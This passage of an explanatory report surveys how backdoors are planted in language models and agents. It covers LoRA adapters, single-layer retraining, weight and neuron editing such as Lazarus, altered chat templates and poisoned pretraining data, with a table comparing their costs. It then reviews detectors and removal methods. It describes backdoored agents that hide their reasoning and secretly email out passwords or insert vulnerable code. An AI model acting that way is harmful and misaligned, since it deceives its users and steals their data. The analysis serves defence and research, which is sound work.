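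The downloader can do little about the attack success rate, which was often 100% in the demonstrations, without knowing the trigger. The other two factors depend on how the user has set up the agent, and they can be kept small even if nobody discovers the backdoor. To reduce them, Microsoft recommends, according to Help Net Security, giving an agent only the permissions it needs, running the code it writes in an isolated environment, limiting its network access, and having a person approve any tool call that could do serious harm.

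None of these measures stops every demonstration. Kaplan's assistant has a legitimate reason to send email, so a rule that allows email also allows the theft unless it restricts the recipients. Human approval helps only if the user sees the call itself, and Kaplan's user sees only a helpful answer because the reasoning and the email are hidden. When the call is visible, approval can still stop an attack. If a user spots nine bad calls in ten, the first attempt succeeds one time in ten, and a failed attempt would probably end the attack because the user would delete the model.

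Kaplan and Goldberg both warn that running a model on one's own machines is no protection. It keeps prompts away from an outside company, but the threat here comes from the model, and the agent program also runs the model's tool calls on a local server. If the server had been cut off from the internet, the agents in these demonstrations could not have sent out the passwords or the research data.

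Isolation would not stop AISLE's backdoor or the vulnerable code that Paxton-Fear's model wrote, because the harm is in software that people build and ship, and the model never needs a connection. Permission settings would also help little. The defence is to review the code for things that should not be in it, as well as for whether it fixes the bug.

The software developer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted input and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Kaplan argues that a backdoored model needs only the way to send data out, because the untrusted input is already in the weights. This is slightly overstated, since an agent with no private data has nothing to leak, and Kaplan's own demonstration relies on the user pasting in confidential data. The backdoor removes the need for separate untrusted input, but taking away either of the other two conditions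 would still prevent the theft.

Goldberg is more pessimistic about permissions in general, arguing that they are a fixed list of what the agent may do and that an attacker needs to find only one path through it. Users will also keep widening the list, because an agent that can do more is more useful. This is a good reason not to rely on permissions alone, but they are the only control in these accounts that works without someone first detecting the backdoor.

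### Researchers who sell the remedy

AISLE, Semgrep, ProjectDiscovery, Chaos Labs, Origin and Red Hat all sell products or services, and most of them sell security. Mada ends by inviting readers to contact the company, and Kaplan ends by showing how Origin's monitoring would have caught the theft. A large part of Red Hat's article explains how to configure Red Hat products. These commercial interests don't make the results wrong, and anyone can run Kaplan's code. But companies have more reason to publish demonstrations that worked than ones that failed, so the published cases don't show what share of attempts succeed.

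Some security professionals think the announcements are overstated. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, told ITPro that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence" in the case of Lazarus, but agreed that companies should prepare. Exabeam is a security company, though Kirkwood was arguing against the alarm.

In each demonstration, the person who built the backdoor also chose the tests. That person knows the trigger and which near-misses the training covered, and naturally tests those. A test would be more informative if someone who didn't know the trigger wrote the prompts and used the model for a week of normal work, but none of these accounts describes such a test. Goldberg's "(relatively)" hints that an ordinary user might notice something odd.

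Every demonstration except AISLE's ran too few tests to give a reliable success rate. Two successes in two attempts, as in Red Hat's repeat, are consistent with a true success rate as low as 22%, and one success in one attempt is consistent with a rate as low as 5%. One working example is enough to show that an attack is possible, but not to estimate the risk to a particular user.

### Labour and adoption

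The advertised budgets appear to leave out labour. Goldberg's team spent a day, which at $50 an hour comes to $400 for one person and more for a team, while training a model of 0.6 billion parameters would cost cents. The researchers were professionals who already knew how to fine-tune a model and build a test, and their accounts don't include the cost of that expertise. AI coding agents can now do much of this work, which lowers the labour cost for attackers and researchers.

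A bigger gap is that the demonstrations start with a victim who is already running the backdoored model. Getting someone to run it may be the expensive part. Semgrep wrote in July that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. A developer who wants gpt-oss-120b can get it from OpenAI for free, so an attacker has to offer something the original lacks. The adapter in the OWASP talk is advertised as a way to get more secure code. ProjectDiscovery's article concerns "abliterated" models, open models whose refusals someone has removed. People who want one have to get it from someone other than the original developer, so they may already be used to trusting strangers.

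The backdoored model also has to be good enough that people keep using it. Few people would run an agent on a model with half a billion parameters, and Kaplan warns visitors that the demonstration model is weak. Crude backdoors can damage a larger model's general abilities. Mada checked that the models still repaired bugs correctly but reports no scores on standard benchmarks, which a careful downloader would check first.

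In one scenario, the attacker loads a backdoored adapter directly onto the victim's server. Red Hat describes a setting in vLLM, a widely used model-serving program, that lets anyone who can reach the server load a new adapter while it is running. The setting is off by default, and vLLM's source code includes a warning to use it only for local development, but Red Hat reports that people sometimes enable it in live systems by copying a test configuration. The attacker could use the adapter and then remove it, leaving the base model unchanged. This requires access to the company's network, and getting that access costs more than a LoRA run.

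## Other ways to plant a backdoor and how their costs compare

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without LoRA by retraining a single layer, editing a few weights directly, changing a text file that comes with the model, or getting poisoned documents into a developer's training data. Some of these methods take less computing power than LoRA, but a LoRA run on a small model costs about a dollar, so they can't save much. The methods differ more in the access and skill they require and in the behaviour they can plant than in cost.

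### Retraining one layer

The blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, which its author built in early 2025 by retraining only the first layer of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The new layer makes the model behave as if its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) contained an extra instruction. In one example, the model added an outside script to web pages it wrote, and in another, it classified every email from the author's domain as safe.

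Training BadSeek took fewer than 100 example system prompts and 30 minutes on an A6000, a workstation GPU. Half an hour on a faster H100 costs about $2, so BadSeek was no cheaper than a LoRA run. It needed less data, though, because its author didn't have to supply examples of malicious output.

BadSeek's author ruled out ordinary LoRA because it usually changes many layers, and the aim was to leave most of the model identical to the original. The post gives no figures for success rate or leakage, so the evidence is a few examples and a public demo. The author took the demo down in March 2025 because of its running costs, which had probably passed the cost of building the model. An obvious flaw was that BadSeek would reveal the hidden order if a user asked for its instructions.

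### Editing weights without a training run

Training changes weights in many small steps. Model editing instead calculates the change that would produce a particular output and applies it directly. Researchers first used it to alter single facts. One early method, ROME, adds a rank-one matrix to an existing weight matrix. This matrix has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA update, but ROME computes it from one stated fact.

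*PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023) used ROME to make GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, differed from the original's by 0.1%. A small difference is expected because the benchmark has nothing to do with the moon landing. Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model under EleutherAI's name with one letter missing, and Hugging Face disabled the page after they said publicly what it was. They admit that the false name only works on people who mistype the real one. Their company, Mithril Security, was building a tool to prove where models come from.

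PoisonGPT changed one fact, while *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used editing to make a trigger work on many kinds of input, with only 15 examples. On GPT-J, the edit took 380 seconds and 32 GB of GPU memory, compared with 16,190 seconds and 70 GB for full fine-tuning. Both methods had a success rate of almost 100% on a sentiment task. The edited model kept its score on unrelated question answering, while the fine-tuned model's score fell from 55.6 to 40.2.

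The time difference is misleading because the fine-tuning run used 67,349 examples. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on 15 examples, it took 200 seconds, compared with 120 for the edit. The edit's real advantage was quality, since fine-tuning on 15 examples gave a 74% success rate and lowered the model's question-answering score by a quarter. Li and colleagues did not compare editing with LoRA, and the outputs they planted were short or simple, such as a class label, a single word or a negative tone.

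### Lazarus

Microsoft's Lazarus, announced in November 2026, is a backdoor method that targets agents. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it repurposes neurons, the small units in a feed-forward block that each respond to some pattern in the input. Many neurons are dormant, meaning that the model's predictions barely change without them. Lazarus rewrites a few dormant neurons in the last block so that they respond to a trigger and together write out a fixed command. In Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, it changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that block.

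| Model | Neurons changed | Example sessions | Attack success rate | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% |

Microsoft describes Lazarus as needing no model training, but the results in the table come from a version that also runs a few hundred training steps on the edited weights. Without those steps, the attack worked in most settings but disturbed the model's ordinary predictions much more. The larger model was harder to attack. Even with 2,393 example sessions, the attack failed in about one in six triggered sessions.

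Zeng and colleagues measured those success rates on recorded sessions, feeding the model a stored transcript and checking whether it predicted the whole command. They leave tests in which the agent acts freely to future work. Agent programs also expect tool calls in different formats, and a real attacker may not know which program the victim uses. When Zeng and colleagues trained one edit to cover several formats, it succeeded in 75% and 26% of cases for two programs whose formats were in the training data, and in 40% for a third whose format was not.

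The edits had little effect on ordinary work. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and each of two edited versions completed 37. With one attempt per task, that gap could be due to chance.

Zeng and colleagues don't report a price. Editing doesn't require a full training run, but the attacker still has to collect example sessions and choose which neurons to change.

### How much skill editing takes

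AI agents now supply some of the specialist knowledge that model editing used to require. According to Zeng and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea of Lazarus on its own in February 2026. The researchers then spent months formalising and testing the method. ITPro reports that Microsoft knew of similar results from researchers at Anthropic and MIT.

Two other papers from November study language models as the editors. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) gives the editor a model, a description of the backdoor and a small set of labelled reviews, and forbids it to fine-tune or compute gradients. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) compares such edits with poisoned fine-tuning. A model edited after clean LoRA training had 95.2% clean accuracy and 0.48% leakage, against 94.9% and 0.38% for a model trained with LoRA on poisoned data. These differences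 are too small to favour either method. The paper doesn't claim that editing takes less compute overall, and a long session with a strong editing model could well cost more than a LoRA run, which costs about a dollar.

Editing requires write access to the weights, which anyone has for their own copy of an open model. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft also warns that an attacker could alter a company's own model through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus.

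### Leaving the weights alone

The method that takes the least compute leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, 2026) describes an attacker who republishes a legitimate model with an altered chat template, the small program that wraps each user message. When a trigger phrase appears, the template adds hidden instructions to the prompt. This needs no GPU or training data, but anyone who reads the template can find the change.

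### Poisoning someone else's training data

Each attacker described so far changes a finished model, and most then have to persuade people to use it. An attacker who gets poisoned text into a developer's training data avoids both steps. The developer unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model, pays for the compute and releases the model under a trusted name.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a test of this route, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the larger models trained on far more clean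 text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Training a model of that size on 260 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² operations. At the GPU speed and rental price used in the earlier cost estimates, that is about 19,000 hours on an H100, or $75,000, none of which the attacker pays.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. A later experiment suggests that teaching a model to run malicious commands takes far more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, or roughly 500,000 documents. In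 the largest model, one type of trigger produced the malicious command on 92.7% of prompts and another on 10.5%, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. The rate for a single attempt is lower.

With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, the weaker trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. The 1.4% result comes from one training run, and Hu and colleagues did not test the stronger trigger with 2,500 documents, so the minimum for command-running backdoors could be well below 500,000 documents.

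Clean training afterwards can weaken this kind of backdoor. In the October 2025 study, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. It is less clear how model size affects what remains after clean post-training. Hu and colleagues found that the stronger trigger's success rose from 13% in their smallest model to 93% in their largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models kept less of a planted preference for one company over another. A model with 65 million parameters retained about 40% of the effect after instruction training, while one with 709 million retained under 15%. Those models are tiny and the planted behaviour differs from the one Hu and colleagues tested, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

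Getting the text into the data is the harder part. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random web page would end up in a training set. They simulated the comments instead of posting them on live sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and data filters kept 5.5% of what was left:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

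At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Graf and colleagues estimate a range of 100,000 to a million pages, and think automated posting could reach that many.

Some datasets are much easier to poison. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of images and captions, would cost about $60. Anthropic argues that the number of poisoned documents was never the attacker's main limit, because someone who could guarantee that one web page was included in the training data could make that page longer.

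### The routes compared

| Route | Access needed | Compute the attacker pays for | Skill | Behaviour shown so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | An open model | Minutes to hours on one GPU, often a few dollars | Ordinary fine-tuning | Labels, biased answers, code changes, tool calls |
| One retrained layer (BadSeek) | An open model | 30 minutes on one GPU | Custom training code | An extra hidden instruction |
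| Model editing (BadEdit) | An open model | 2 to 6 minutes on one GPU | Specialist | Labels, single words, negative tone |
| Neuron editing (Lazarus) | An open model, or write access to a company's stored weights | No full training run; no price reported | Specialist, or a capable coding agent | One short, fixed command |
| Altered chat template | An open model's files | None | Ordinary programming | Hidden instructions added to the prompt |
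| Poisoned pretraining data | A way into a developer's training data | None for training | Writing many documents that pass data filters | Gibberish with 250 documents; commands with far more |

Poisoning the training data could reach the most people, because users of the model would be trusting its real developer. It is also the hardest method to control. Unlike someone who publishes an adapter, the attacker doesn't know which documents the developer will keep or how later training will change the model, and can't test the result until the model is released.

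### What LoRA adds

Some other methods need less compute than LoRA, but LoRA lets the attacker specify a behaviour with examples and leave standard software to work out which weights to change. The examples can train the model to respond to meaning as well as to exact words. Mada's adapters recognised Linux kernel code as a category and fitted the extra line into a working repair. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) tests defences on adapters with five kinds of backdoor, including one that responds to a topic, one that responds to a phrase that fits its context, and one that responds only when three separate triggers appear together.

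Direct editing can do more than Lazarus and BadEdit show. Zeng and colleagues cite edits that respond to whole concepts and others that produce free-form text. They add that spreading an edit across several layers means losing exact control of the wording as the output gets longer. BadSeek's hidden instruction could also apply to a whole class of tasks, such as writing web pages, although BadSeek required custom code.

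Full fine-tuning can teach anything LoRA can, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that researchers use both to build test backdoors. Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiments used full fine-tuning, while BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of backdoor attacks, uses LoRA for all its data-poisoning attacks. But full fine-tuning needs far more GPU memory than LoRA, so of the methods that can teach a complicated, context-dependent behaviour from examples, LoRA is the one most people could run on hardware they already own.

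## Tests of detection and removal

Someone who downloads an adapter or a merged model can look for a backdoor, or try to remove one without finding it. Researchers have tested both approaches, and the results depend heavily on what the defender starts with. One method needs only the model's files, while others need the original base model, clean adapters, or a good guess at the harm the attacker wants to cause.

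### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 needs the least. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, designed it for a defender who has the model's files but knows nothing about the trigger. It exploits a side effect of poisoning: a backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoned examples better than its clean ones. The scan has four steps:

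1. The scanner prompts the model with nothing but the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and the model writes whatever comes next. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different sampling settings. A backdoored model often writes near-copies of its poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. The scanner collects strings that keep recurring in these outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
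3. It cuts the strings into short candidate triggers, puts each one in front of three ordinary questions, and scores the model's reaction.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of 24 other questions and compares the answers with the model's normal ones. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three terms, and a low total marks a likely trigger:

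L = γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div

L_attn is the average attention from the question's tokens to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent measures how unpredictable the output is, and a trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the output nearly certain. L_div measures how likely the model's ordinary answer is when the candidate is in the prompt. A real trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

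Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of them using full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA, and downloaded the other two. The trigger produced a fixed reply in 41 models, and the scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. The other six models wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner detected five. In one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

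The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. Two earlier detectors did worse on the same backdoored models. One needed to know the hidden behaviour in advance, and the other failed to finish within 24 hours on one family of models.

The scanner's main weakness is that it suits only some kinds of backdoor. Microsoft says it works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and it needs a trigger that the model can write out as a string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scan's first step on a model whose backdoor was triggered by a subject, enthusiasm for the Harry Potter books. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to that subject, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The test used a single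 sampling setting, whereas Microsoft sweeps through hundreds, so it did not fully reproduce the scan. Still, Mada's backdoored coding models responded to Linux kernel code in general, and no single string represents that category.

### Lelle's two detectors

Lelle built detectors for adapters instead of whole models. The first, a probe test, puts a range of short phrases in front of prompt injections and records how often each phrase makes the classifier label an injection harmless. Lelle uses the outlier gap to look for narrow backdoors, which few phrases set off, and the mean attack rate across all the phrases to look for broad ones. The defender has to know what a wrong answer looks like, which is easy for a classifier with two labels and much harder for a general assistant.

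The second detector measures the adapter's weight updates without running the model. For each weight matrix that the adapter changes, it computes the size of the update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions), then takes the standard deviation of these sizes across the adapter. In Lelle's small Qwen models, backdoor training enlarged the updates to the feed-forward matrices more than those to other matrices, increasing the variation in size.

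Lelle reports the results as AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of backdoored adapters caught against the share of clean ones wrongly flagged. The number has a simpler meaning. Pick one backdoored adapter and one clean adapter at random, and AUC is the chance that the detector gives the backdoored one the higher score:

AUC = (pairs in the right order + half the tied pairs) / (number of backdoored × number of clean)

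A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

On 34 adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe test had an AUC of 1.00 when some of the probes resembled the trigger. When none did, the AUC was about 0.92, and the test detected 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters without flagging any clean ones. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a downloader, who cannot know whether any probe resembles the trigger. On adapters with Lelle's longer second trigger, the outlier gap failed entirely.

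The weight statistic also scored 1.00 on those 34 adapters, and it detected every backdoored adapter that the probe test missed. It did not carry over to other base models.

| Base model | Adapters | AUC of the standard deviation | Best alternative weight statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 34 | 1.00 | – |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 19 backdoored, 4 clean | 0.65 | 0.70 or less |
| Llama, 1 billion | 6 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

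On the 7-billion-parameter model, an adapter's random starting values affected its weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. Some of the 19 backdoored adapters were trained on only three or five poisoned examples, too few for a reliable backdoor, so there may have been little to detect in them. The AUC of 0.65 is also a rough figure because the test included only four clean adapters. Each clean adapter appears in a quarter of the 76 pairs of backdoored and clean adapters, so one unusual clean adapter could move the AUC by up to 0.25.

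The perfect separation of clean and backdoored adapters for Llama, which used the average size of the updates instead of their spread, also calls for caution. If three of the six adapters were clean, a statistic unrelated to backdoors would separate them perfectly by chance one time in 20, and Lelle tried several statistics.

A perfect AUC doesn't give a defender a working detector either, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The weight statistic separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly within each of ranks 8, 16 and 32, but the cut-off that worked at rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. A defender can read an adapter's rank from its configuration file, but needs clean adapters of that rank for the same base model to set the right cut-off.

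The probe test's cut-off carried over from the small Qwen model to the larger one and to Llama, so Lelle recommends the test for checking adapters from public hubs. But four clean adapters are too few to establish its false alarm rate. A test that wrongly flagged half of all clean adapters would still have a 1 in 16 chance of flagging none of the four.

### A classifier trained on thousands of adapters

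Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, trained a neural network to recognize backdoored adapters from their weights. They made 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters in many configurations, then trained the network on 80% of them and tested it on the rest.

The shapes of an adapter's A and B matrices depend on its rank, so PEFTGuard first multiplies them together, which gives a matrix of the same size whatever the rank. For Llama-2-7B, it stacks the products for two weight matrices in each of 32 layers into a block of 64 × 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 1.07 billion. A convolutional layer shrinks the block, and a few ordinary layers then classify the adapter as clean or backdoored.

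PEFTGuard correctly identified whether an adapter was backdoored 98.3% to 100% of the time across 11 combinations of dataset and attack, and across seven base models. On one sentiment task where it reached 99%, four earlier detectors scored between 50% and 88%, and 50% is no better than guessing. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, have the training data or run the model, but does need a collection of example adapters.

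These figures are open to doubt because the test adapters were made in the same way as the training ones, from the same datasets and always with 5% poisoned examples. An adapter from an unknown source is unlikely to match either. Sun and colleagues report that the classifier also recognised attacks, adapter types and ranks that it had not seen in training, which answers part of the objection. They do not report the same for unseen base models, and Lelle's results suggest that a detector based on weights is most likely to fail when the base model is new to it.

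When backdoors are rare, even a detector with 99% accuracy can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches every backdoor but also flags 1% of clean adapters. It will flag about 11 of every 1,000 adapters, and about ten of those will be clean.

### Searching for the trigger when the harm is known

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests the case where a defender has the model's weights and knows which harm to look for, such as a model that stops refusing dangerous requests, but has no training data and no clean version of the model to compare against. The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models built on six open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The hidden behaviours are dropping refusals, labelling harmful messages as safe, turning negative in tone, and disparaging one named person.

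The first test used the model's own gradients to search for the trigger. The search starts with a short string at the end of a prompt and changes it token by token to make the feared behaviour more likely. Neither the standard search nor modified versions found a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make the model misbehave but are unrelated to the backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues did better with a cruder method. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, attached each entry to about 150 prompts and ranked the entries by how often the harmful behavior appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. This was easier than a real search, where the defender doesn't know the trigger and can't add it to the list. A defender could scan a model's whole vocabulary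 for a one-token trigger, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token phrases.

Ranking the real trigger first also means little when almost any token can change the model's output. On one Qwen model with a backdoor in its safety labels, 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label. On another Qwen model, the real trigger ranked 345th. Some of the 800 models hardly have a backdoor to find. Sentiment backdoors worked on at most 5% of triggered prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

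To tell planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how a candidate affects the link between the model's refusals and its weights. Let B(θ, x) be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal for a prompt x, where θ stands for the weights. They compute

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

which records how a small change to the prompt alters the refusal signal's dependence on each weight. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, is the biggest such effect that any small change can have. Each candidate c then gets a ratio:

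ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

ρ stays fairly high under a jailbreak, which weakens the refusal signal but leaves the mechanism behind it mostly connected, and drops under a planted trigger because the computation bypasses that mechanism. Keeping only candidates with a low ρ removed most of the jailbreaks from the shortlist and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues report in a blog post about the project that a scan combining this ratio with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. The simple look-up's result of 14 out of 28 (50%) is higher, but it includes first-place rankings on models where nearly every token worked.

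Triggers based on meaning were easier to find. In a Llama model with a backdoor tied to phrases about Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, up to 97% of the time. A defender therefore only has to guess a subject close to the trigger's subject.

Qin, Hua and colleagues used the model's internal activations to approach the same problem. They assumed that the defender knows the hidden action and trained a vector that makes the model perform it when added to those activations. They then tried to interpret the vector to find out what triggers the action. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

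### Whether the test backdoors are realistic

Hughes and colleagues argue that simple fine-tuning on poisoned examples, as in their own models, tends to "fry the models", leaving damage that any serious audit would notice. They conclude that nobody would put such a model into production. Several of their models became easier to jailbreak in general. The refusal backdoors leaked in the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models, which complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests without any trigger. Changes in scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, ranged from −7.5 to +10 points.

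They also think the wrong triggers get the attention. They worry most about a backdoor that depends on the model's awareness of its situation, which searching for trigger tokens would not find. A detector that fails on crude backdoors will probably fail on better ones, but success on crude backdoors is much weaker evidence that it would catch the better ones.

Hughes and colleagues describe the same models more favorably, calling the backdoors high-quality. On the other three benchmarks, the scores stayed within about 2.5 points of those of clean fine-tuned models. The TruthfulQA shift is also hard for a downloader to use for detection, because it was measured against a matching model trained without the poisoned examples, which a downloader doesn't have. Honest fine-tuning can move benchmark scores too.

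The damage a backdoor does seems to depend on the hidden behaviour. Refusal is a general habit of a model, so training that breaks it under one condition can easily weaken it under others. Lelle's classifier and Mada's coding models had narrower backdoors and showed no comparable damage in the reported tests. The criticism also applies only if someone audits the model. A company choosing a model for its customers may do so, but Lelle notes that people who download adapters often do no more than a quick check.

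Hughes and colleagues also make the stronger claim that defending against a good backdoor is impossible without knowing what harm to look for. Every model has countless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish on request, and only their effect distinguishes the malicious ones. Microsoft's scanner did find 36 backdoors without this knowledge, but those backdoors produced one fixed reply, which is suspicious in itself. For the models that wrote insecure code, step 4 of the scan ran a program that counts security flaws, so the testers had in effect specified the harm in advance.

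### Comparison with the original weights

A defender who has the base model can subtract its weights from those of the download. For a merged LoRA checkpoint, the difference is BA, a matrix of rank at most r. A standard matrix decomposition splits BA into two thin matrices with the same product, which are equivalent to the original adapter, so the defender can run adapter detectors on them. Rounding in the saved file adds a little noise, but the r real components should stand out above it. If the publisher named the wrong base model, the difference will be large and of high rank nearly everywhere, which is itself a warning sign.

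Every fine-tune differs from its base model, so a defender has to determine what kind of difference it is. After its Lazarus research on rewritten neurons, Microsoft recommended comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security. Benign fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas implanted neurons show up as large changes to a few weight vectors. Advanced AI agents could spot such changes when researchers asked them to look, but reliable detection still required the original weights. Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos cautioned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

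This signature is of little use against LoRA. A LoRA backdoor is fine-tuning, and its changes spread over many matrices, as a benign adapter's do. The comparison shows where the update is and how large, but not what it does. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes WeightWatch, a method for the harder problem of working out which behaviours fine-tuning added, given the fine-tuned model and its base but none of the training data.

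### Why further training leaves backdoors in place

If detection is unreliable, a defender could treat every download as suspect and try to train out any backdoor. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper (2024), the usual starting point for work on this approach, tested it on models built with hidden behaviours, such as writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The standard kinds of safety training, which are supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, all failed to remove the backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains against them, even made the backdoors harder to detect.

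Training corrects a model where its output is wrong. If the trigger never appears in the training data, a backdoored model already gives good answers on all of it, so nothing in the training corrects the backdoor. Adversarial training may teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the backdoor.

Fine-tuning on clean data also failed to remove backdoors from LoRA adapters. *LoRA-Patch* reports that, for backdoored maths adapters on Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate was 76.8% before this fine-tuning and 78.4% after.

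Pruning, which removes parts of the network, does not reliably remove backdoors either. Hughes and colleagues pruned their backdoored models, hoping that a backdoor would occupy a small region and general ability a large one. Deleting half of the feed-forward layers cut the success rate of refusal backdoors from about 21% to 7%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With sentiment backdoors, 90% pruning reduced MMLU scores to chance, yet the backdoor fired on 61% to 81% of triggered prompts, up from 46%.

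### Overwriting an unknown backdoor with a known one

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a defense against unknown backdoors. The defender trains a second backdoor into the suspect model, using a trigger they chose, and then trains it out, hoping to remove the unknown one too. This requires the ability to fine-tune the model but no knowledge of the attack.

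The experiments used Qwen3-8B as an agent with access to tools such as email, files and a bank account. The original backdoors made it do things like delete a file or transfer money, and worked nearly 100% of the time. The table shows what happened to the original backdoor after the first step alone, across 115 experiments.

| Original backdoor after the defender planted a second one | Share |
|---|---|
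| Erased | 56% |
| Rerouted: the old trigger now sets off the defender's planted behaviour | 19% |
| Weakened | 10% |
| Fully intact | 15% |

The paper prints the last three figures without a percentage sign, but only as percentages do they add up with the first.

When the two triggers were of the same type, for example two place names, the original backdoor never survived in its own form. Huang and colleagues think the model had a single association between that type of trigger and an action, which the second round of training overwrote. A defender doesn't know the hidden trigger's type, but could try more than one type.

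The second step, training the known backdoor out, accounted for most of the remaining drop in the original backdoor's success rate. Huang and colleagues report detailed results for 40 runs. In 22 of them, they taught the model to ignore the defender's trigger and do the user's task, and the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21. In the other 18, they taught it to announce the trigger and decline, and the rate ended below 5% in 14. The first approach lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about four points, a meaningful loss for a model that completed only 50% to 69% of them to begin with.

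A model with several hidden backdoors was harder to clean. Planting the defender's backdoor erased only 28 of 78 original backdoors (36%), but training the defender's backdoor out again left the original below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

This is a much better record than safety training has, but it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model. The same team built both the original and the defensive backdoors, using the same set of triggers and actions and one training schedule. An attacker's backdoor in a coding model might have less in common with the defender's. The researchers also knew the original trigger, so they could test whether it still worked. A downloader who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether removal succeeded, as it did in 35 runs, or left something behind, as it did in five. Even in a cleaned model, Huang and colleagues found traces of the old trigger in the intermediate layers,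 although the model no longer acted on it.

### Mixing and steering

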